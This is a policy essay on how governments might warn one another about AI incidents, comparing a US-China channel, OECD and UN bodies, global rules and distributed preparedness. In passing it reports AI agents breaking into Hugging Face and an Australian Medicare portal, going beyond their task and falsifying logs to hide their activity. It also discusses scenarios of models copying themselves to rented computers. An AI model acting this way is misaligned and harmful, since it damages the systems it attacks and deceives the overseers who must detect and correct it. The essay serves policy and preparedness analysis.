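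The next round of talks was due in November, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Beforehand, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country saw the risks. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that current relations would allow.

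### Why the channel needs domestic reporting

A government can warn other countries only about incidents it knows about. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other.

The American side of this chain is weak because no general federal rule requires developers to report incidents, and California's law might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. The attack caused no known injuries or billion-dollar damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, but it is unclear whether that would have been enough to require a report. When a developer reports an incident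 to California, state officials may inform the federal government but don't have to. The US government might therefore first learn from China that a similar agent had broken into a Chinese bank.

China's reporting rules for network operators may alert the government to attacks on Chinese systems, but it is less clear that a Chinese developer would have to report its own agent for breaking into a system abroad.

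If companies police themselves, governments will hear only what the companies choose to tell them. OpenAI waited 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. A direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have shortened that delay if nobody in Washington knew about the breach.

### What the OECD, the safety institutes and the UN can do

The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework gives countries 29 criteria for describing incidents in the same way, so that regulators in Japan and Canada, for example, can compare their records. The framework is voluntary and doesn't require anyone to send a report to another country.

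The OECD also runs an incident monitor that scans more than 150,000 news articles a day. Gomez and colleagues report that the monitor takes one to four days to process an event, doesn't check whether the articles are accurate, and favours English-language sources. If new articles appear after four days, the monitor may record them as a separate incident. One entry, the OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026), is an AI-generated summary that misspells Bessent's name and describes diplomatic talks in which no harm had occurred. The monitor is useful for studying trends, but it can't warn anyone about an incident that journalists haven't discovered.

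Ten founding members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Kenya and Singapore, but not China or Brazil, set up an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The institutes mainly compare ways of testing models. In an emergency, their staff could ask colleagues abroad to check whether a jailbreak also worked on other models, and they might already know who to call. But an institute can't warn the network about an incident its own government hasn't told it about. Australia was a founding member, yet its AI Safety Institute didn't learn of the Medicare breach until nine days after OpenAI's email reached another Australian agency.

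In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue between governments on AI. The panel assesses evidence and publishes an annual report, which could help countries learn from past incidents. Neither body is responsible for receiving urgent reports or coordinating containment. Both are open to countries that belong to none of the smaller groups, so governments could use the dialogue to agree on a list of emergency contacts.

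### Secrecy, false alarms and speed

A useful warning can also help an attacker. If an AI agent breaks in through an unknown software flaw, the victim needs to know where the flaw is, but the same information would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. Triolo told VOA that the US-China channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. American officials might hesitate to give Beijing details of a flaw that American power companies had not yet fixed.

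The first message could leave most of this out and give the time of the attack, the systems that may be affected, the internet addresses the agent used, and whether it is still active. A recipient can block addresses and disconnect a server without knowing how the model works. Details of the flaw could follow once a fix is available, or go directly to the company that makes the software.

Fear of blame also discourages countries from warning each other. In civil aviation, official accident investigations are meant only to prevent further accidents, not to decide who was at fault. Gomez and colleagues consider this essential to getting airlines and crews to report near misses. Warnings between countries could follow the EU's Code of Practice, which doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Victims would still be free to prove their case by other means.

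False alarms are unavoidable if countries are to act before anyone has confirmed the cause of an incident. If there were too many, officials would start to ignore warnings, and even a single one could lead a government to block a harmless service that hospitals rely on. A separate alert level helps by letting a country share a suspicion without asking others to mobilise. The UN's humanitarian agencies did the opposite in 2018, when they replaced three levels of emergency with a single yes-or-no decision. That works for releasing money and staff, but it would work badly for early warnings. A country that sends an alert should also have to follow up by a set time, even if only to say that it was wrong.

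Warnings between countries can help when an incident unfolds slowly, but some incidents move too fast. The hackers behind the SolarWinds campaign had access for about 14 months before anyone found them, and their compromised software updates reached about 18,000 organisations. A warning in the second month would have protected many of them. The NotPetya attack of 2017, however, spread almost immediately and did more than $10 billion of damage. In the stock market crash of May 2010, automated trading helped wipe out nearly $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes, though prices soon recovered. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far. A power grid could likewise have limits that automatically disconnect an AI system, without waiting for a warning from another country.

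### Countries outside the channels

The public description of the US-China channel includes no provision for warning third countries. If an American agent attacked a Brazilian power company, the United States would have no duty under the channel to tell Brazil, even if it was already discussing the agent with China. The nuclear convention, by contrast, requires the state where an accident happened to notify countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

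The two governments could add a similar duty without negotiating a global treaty. If either learned of a victim in another country, it would have to tell that country's cybersecurity agency within, say, 24 hours. George Chen, a consultant quoted by ABC News, thinks the mechanism could set a precedent for other countries. The G20, whose leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, would be a natural place to exchange contacts because it includes Australia, Brazil and India as well as the United States and China.

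Some countries would need help as well as a warning. Gomez and colleagues include a question about whether the affected country can cope, but their written decision rule doesn't cover what happens if it can't. A government that learns an AI agent is inside its water system may have nobody who can find the agent, so the warning should include the phone number of a team that can help.

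## The arguments for global rules and for distributed preparedness

A duty to warn other countries would still let each government decide what its own developers may build. Supporters of global rules think warnings would come too late, because countries would issue them only once a dangerous model exists. Supporters of distributed preparedness reply that common rules may take decades or never arrive, and that countries can train response teams and protect hospitals in the meantime.

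### Why common rules appeal

Australians had no say in how closely OpenAI watched the agent that entered the Medicare portal. The best time to prevent the break-in was before the agent started running, but Australia does not make the laws of the country where that could have been done.

Governments that regulate alone also fear losing the industry. Mengesha describes regulators trying to hold developers to account without driving them abroad. Frontier developers would find it hard to move, but the fear affects policy even if none of them do. Wilkinson and colleagues report that France and Germany, citing competitiveness, lobbied successfully to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. If all countries accepted the same obligations, none could attract companies by offering weaker ones.

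One lax state can also undermine the precautions of the others. Özcan and colleagues describe a 2024 assessment in which some developers had robust safety procedures and others had no structured framework. If a careless developer publishes its model's weights, attackers can use the model against people in any country, including those with strict rules.

Around the UN General Assembly of September 2025, more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called for global "red lines" for AI that nobody may cross, on matters from child safety to biological and nuclear risks. The organisers wanted governments to agree on them by the end of 2026, which no longer looks achievable. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump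 says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

### Checking and enforcing the rules

Users can check whether some red lines are being followed, such as a ban on chatbots that pose as humans. A ban on training models that can design a deadly virus is much harder to check, because inspectors would need access to the company before anyone knew what the model could do. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers publish different thresholds for dangerous abilities and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one.

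Governments also have much less money for this work than the companies they would inspect. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major developers spend in a week. China's refusal to let third parties examine model weights and training makes a treaty even harder.

If inspectors did find a violation, most international institutions could do little about it, because they cannot overrule a state. Many also decide by consensus, so their agreements go only as far as the least willing government will accept. Some governments decline even commitments that carry no penalties. The declaration from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not endorse it. A binding treaty without the United States would not cover any of the developers identified in the cross-border incidents of 2026.

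### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models' abilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two main reasons are that AI has begun to help build its own successors and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face went far beyond their task. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

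Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. He concedes that this last step would be considerably harder, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

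Only the last step would produce global rules, and Amodei supports them on the condition that a slowdown does not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China. Although this position makes the plan easier to defend in Washington, it makes the Chinese government less likely to accept it. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes an accusation in China's *Global Times* that the plan would use "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back.

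The outside evaluators are the most useful part for incident response. Anthropic unilaterally committed to using them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An evaluator at OpenAI might have seen both the agents' message board in May and the alert of 27 June, and connected the two. The evaluators would also report incidents, but how much this helps other countries depends largely on who receives the reports. If the reports had gone only to the company's board or the US government, Australia would have been no better off.

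Amodei also answers the objection that rules take too long. He wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislators work on laws. But this gives companies more power, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but observes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. If today's leading companies agreed on a pace among themselves, it could protect their lead as well as the public.

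*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published in November, proposed principles for legislation. This partly meets this objection, since legislators answer to voters. A global regulator would raise the same objection on a larger scale. If one body could halt training anywhere, companies and governments would compete to control it, and its mistakes would affect every country.

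### What Xi has proposed

At the APEC summit in November 2025, Chinese President Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. He said it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Chinese officials have said the organization could be based in Shanghai.

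He went further at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, calling for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That summer he also called for early warning and emergency response systems and said AI should always remain under human control.

Other proposals aim to widen access to AI. Xi offered to help developing countries build their AI abilities, and later suggested an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). These might interest Brazil more than new rules would. But a Brazilian hospital that moved to the shared cloud could become dependent on Chinese firms instead of American ones, and the export controls that China proposed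 in October could prevent it from using the best Chinese models.

Xi's request to Trump on 19 November 2026 was narrower. He asked for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to prevent security risks, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, as EconoTimes describes it, mentions no specific safety mechanism. The public descriptions of Xi's proposals also leave out who would check that countries obeyed common rules and what would happen if they didn't.

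### Trump's objection

The same day, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people must manage very carefully. According to Daily Sabah, he has repeatedly argued that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

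A rule would do that if it bound American companies more tightly than Chinese ones. If both countries faced the same limits and each could check the other's compliance, in principle neither would lose ground. Trump's argument is therefore strongest against rules that are hardest to check, such as rules on training, and much weaker against a rule that, for example, requires every developer to answer an emergency call within an hour.

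His statement also does not rule out cooperation. He rejects common obligations on what developers may build, but he had agreed to the incident channel with China two months earlier, and his government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Another president could disagree with him, but governments preparing for an incident next year have to plan for his position.

### The case for preparing separately

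Mengesha starts from the premise that prevention will probably fail sometimes. If developers made 100 separate dangerous mistakes and safeguards had a 99% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one got through would be about 63%. The outcome then depends on whether companies, cloud providers and governments know what the others will do. Mengesha calls their failure to work this out in advance the "coordination gap".

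The gap persists partly because a company that slows a release or keeps a response team on standby bears the cost, while competitors, hospitals and foreign governments share the benefits. Companies also have reasons to stay vague about what would make them stop, since a precise promise gives them less room to bargain with regulators.

Global coordination could in theory fix this, but Mengesha considers it unrealistic for now because it would require governments that distrust one another to agree on threats, standards and penalties. The alternative is to start within one country, between two friendly governments, or in one industry, using procedures that other groups can connect to later. Those groups need compatible procedures but not identical laws.

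Mengesha's main proposal is a "Scenario Response Registry". An independent panel would choose crisis scenarios. Developers, cloud firms, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and overlaps, and the panel would revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents. Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation, and those that failed to act as promised might forfeit a bond.

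Suppose a developer, a cloud firm and a government each plan for a model that copies itself to rented computers. The developer plans to ask the cloud firm to disconnect the computers. The cloud firm plans to wait for a government order. The government plans to issue the order once the developer confirms that the model belongs to the developer, which the developer can't do without the cloud firm's records. Each plan looks sensible by itself, but anyone who read all three would see that nobody would act first.

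Mengesha acknowledges that a registry could fail in several ways. Organisations might file impressive plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and companies might persuade the panel to leave out inconvenient scenarios. If registries were national, Brazil would also learn nothing about OpenAI's plans unless the United States shared the relevant parts.

Mengesha accepts that prevention still deserves priority for risks to humanity's survival, since nobody can recover from extinction. Mengesha argues only that, after years of attention to prevention, an extra dollar or hour may now do more good if spent on response.

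### What a prepared government would need

The paper by Mengesha and colleagues on capability-based planning tries to list the abilities that preparedness requires. Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then plan for those at the top. An influenza pandemic ranked first on Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease that, like COVID-19, could be spread by people without symptoms. The paper therefore looks for abilities that would help in many different crises, without estimating which crisis is most likely.

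They defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model already in use, and listed 65. They also assembled 28 scenarios covering loss of control, extreme concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each pairing of capability and scenario, a rater would judge whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater would then score its effectiveness and its side effects on scales of one to three.

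The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Team members rated each capability themselves, at most twice, so the results demonstrate the method but are weak evidence about the world, as the team acknowledges.

Even so, the results suggest a problem for small countries. The team judged that all but one of the 13 capabilities would generally need preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, a government with 11 of the 12 might achieve almost nothing. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work at once only about 28% of the time.

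Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. But the team found that mobilising institutions could decide the outcome of a crisis in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed models. A government can therefore start appointing lead agencies and exchanging contacts now, but it will also need a way to stop a deployed model, or a partner that can.

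The method assumes a competent government and does not measure what any real one can do. Ethiopia may be unable to afford most of the list, and a wealthier country without large data centres can't cut off computers abroad. Countries could share some of the work, and Wilkinson and colleagues suggest regional crisis hubs and shared facilities for investigating attacks and monitoring AI systems. This would also reduce duplication, since neighbouring countries probably don't each need a laboratory to examine the same model.

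Sharing a regional response team does less to reduce dependence on foreign firms. The team might trace an attack to an American model within minutes, then wait hours for the developer to answer. Before a crisis, governments could require developers to staff an emergency line as a condition of selling AI services in their region. Ten countries acting together would be more likely to secure one than Ethiopia alone.

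### Weakest member, strongest member or total

Economists have studied a similar choice in other kinds of protection. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds part of the sea wall. The water comes in at the lowest point, so the weakest effort determines everyone's safety. In his opposite case, a ring of missile batteries fires at one incoming warhead, and a single good shot protects everyone. In ordinary cases, protection depends on the sum of people's efforts.

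Scott Barrett applied this thinking to countries in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Eradicating smallpox required success everywhere, because one remaining outbreak could have spread the disease again. Deflecting an asteroid would require only one capable country. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the combined reductions of all countries.

Suppose three countries each do a job, and their work scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The right way to combine the scores depends on the job.

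| Job | What counts | Result | If the weakest country improves from 0.2 to 0.5 | If the strongest improves from 0.9 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing dangerous training | Weakest country, min(q) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Switching off a hosted model | Strongest country, max(q) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Protecting hospitals | Total of all q | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The best argument for global rules is that one developer can publish a model that endangers everyone, so preventing dangerous training depends on the country with the weakest controls. Countries with stronger controls would have a reason to help that country, since further improvements at home would not make them safer. But a country without the chips or staff to train such a model doesn't pose this risk, however poor its laws, so for now the rules would mainly need to cover the United States and China.

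A single government with authority over the provider can shut down a hosted model, as the June order showed. The result depends on that government's ability, so a treaty that improved other countries' shutdown powers would add little. Those countries need a way to get that government to act. If a model has copied itself to computers in all three countries, every copy must be stopped, so the result again depends on the weakest country. If thousands of people have downloaded the weights, even the strongest country would have almost no ability to stop every copy.

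Hospitals are different because most of the benefit stays in the country that does the work. Brazil's work protects Brazilian patients whether or not Portugal does anything, and the total measures overall protection, assuming the countries have similar numbers of patients. Distributed preparedness makes most sense in this case. The example also shows the value of helping poorer countries, because there is more room to improve on 0.2 than on 0.9.

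Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort tends to come closer to what the group needs when the outcome depends on the weakest member, because nobody can leave the work to others. When it depends on the strongest member, the others can do less and rely on that member, much as Britain had to rely on Washington in June.

To agree on rules against dangerous training, countries would first need to agree on which training is dangerous. Mengesha cites an experiment by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which players had to jointly contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know exactly how much was enough. AI developers face similar uncertainty, since nobody knows at what point a model becomes too dangerous to build.

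### When responders fail together

Another advantage of distributed preparedness is that several responders can back each other up. How much this helps depends on whether they fail for separate reasons.

Suppose any one of three national teams could contain an attack, and each fails 30% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three fail in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%, of cases. Now suppose all three run their tools on the same cloud service, and in 20% of cases a fault in that service, like the Microsoft outage in November, disables them all. In the other 80%, their failures are unrelated, as before. The chance that all three fail rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027 = 0.2216, or about 22%.

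This calculation treats the common fault as a risk on top of each team's own 30%. If the 30% already included it, the answer would be about 20%, so the conclusion hardly changes.

Adding a fourth team of the same kind would reduce the 22% only to about 21%, while halving the chance of the common fault to 10% would reduce it to about 12%. A region with money for one more project should therefore probably move a team to a different cloud provider, or give it tools that work offline, before hiring another team.

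If global rules set a single threshold for dangerous models and it was wrong, every country could miss the same dangerous model. Different national tests might catch it, if countries shared their results. This is a good reason for countries to agree on how to report and respond to incidents while letting testers use different methods.

### Overlapping institutions and certified countries

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a single international body with a patchwork of overlapping ones, drawing on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. A central body can have more political influence and save states from attending dozens of meetings. It can also be slow to create and hard to change. Strict rules may keep some states from joining, so a body that tries to include every state may end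 up with weak ones. Some designs combine common obligations with separate institutions.

A patchwork of bodies can adapt faster, but it lets states and companies choose the forum that suits them best. A developer might report a break-in to whichever body asked the fewest questions. The three authors thought a well-designed central body could be valuable, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than having several. Governments could reduce the danger of shopping around for a forum after an incident by requiring any body that receives a report to pass it to the countries affected.

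Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Each state would license and inspect its own developers. An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify states whose regulation met them, much as international bodies audit how states oversee airlines and shipping. Certified states could refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states, or to sell those states specialised chips.

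This scheme deals directly with the weakest-member problem. A country with lax regulation would lose trade, including in chips, until it improved, and having fewer chips would make dangerous AI training harder. Inspectors would examine the national regulator, so they might need less access to a developer's secrets. That could make the scheme easier for China to accept, although other countries would have to trust the Chinese regulator's findings.

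The penalties would work badly against the United States, which is home to the biggest developers and chip designers. If Brazil banned products made with American AI, it would hurt its own hospitals and banks first. Trump opposes "globalist" regulation, which presumably includes certification. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so an escaped military model could fall outside the system.

Certification could still start modestly, with willing countries certifying one another's ability to respond to an attack. They would check that each country has a staffed emergency desk, the legal power to disconnect rented computers, and a procedure for preserving evidence. The countries could then rely on one another in an attack, even if they disagreed about what developers should be allowed to train.

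### Agreements prepared for after a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think governments may accept stronger rules only after something goes badly wrong, so they want diplomats to draft agreements now and keep them ready. Each draft would set the main obligations, include separate parts that governments could adopt depending on the crisis, and use existing bodies to monitor the obligations. Crossing an agreed red line, such as using AI to design a biological weapon, could set off a prepared procedure.

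Supporters of drafting global rules early point to hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigeration. American officials drafted an amendment to phase them down years before governments were ready to agree. Once there was political support, negotiators had a text to work from, and countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The example shows that drafting early can save time, but the negotiators still needed years of ordinary diplomacy and had no emergency to manage.

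Three past crises give a better idea of what might happen. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had the authority and staff to act. Governments then made the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation, created the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers, and agreed on stricter banking rules, known as Basel III. Poorer countries also suffered but had little influence over the new rules.

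In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million and the world around $8 billion. One independent researcher protected everyone by registering an internet address, which stopped the spread. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain later centralised its response to such attacks, while international arrangements changed very little because no institution had the authority or a prepared plan.

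During COVID-19, when governments should have cooperated most, they blamed one another, competed for vaccines and argued about where the virus came from. Officials counted more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The pandemic agreement that followed is weak or non-binding on important points, such as sharing vaccines fairly.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is more likely to produce lasting rules if the harm is obvious, all the major powers suffer alike, people trust the experts, and suitable institutions already exist. Three cases can't prove this, particularly since people still dispute how well the financial reforms worked. But the conditions are a reason not to assume that disaster will bring governments together.

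An AI crisis could easily fail that check. If an American AI agent shut down hospitals in Brazil and India, the harm would be obvious, but the United States would not share it. Brazil and India would demand an explanation from Washington, and the developer might dispute for weeks whether its agent was responsible. That would look more like COVID-19 than the financial crisis. By contrast, a failure that hit American, Chinese and European banks on the same morning would give the United States, China and Europe a reason to cooperate, and their central bankers already know one another.

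The smaller incidents of 2026 led to planned reporting rules in Australia and a bilateral channel between the United States and China, but not to global rules. A worse incident might, but political attention fades quickly, and governments without a draft could spend the weeks when attention is highest deciding what to ask for. Countries such as Brazil, India and Singapore could write a draft now. The draft could specify who must answer an emergency call, what evidence companies must keep, and when a provider must switch off a model that is attacking another country. The United States would have to sign the shutdown rule for it to work on American models, and it is more likely to consider a draft that already exists.
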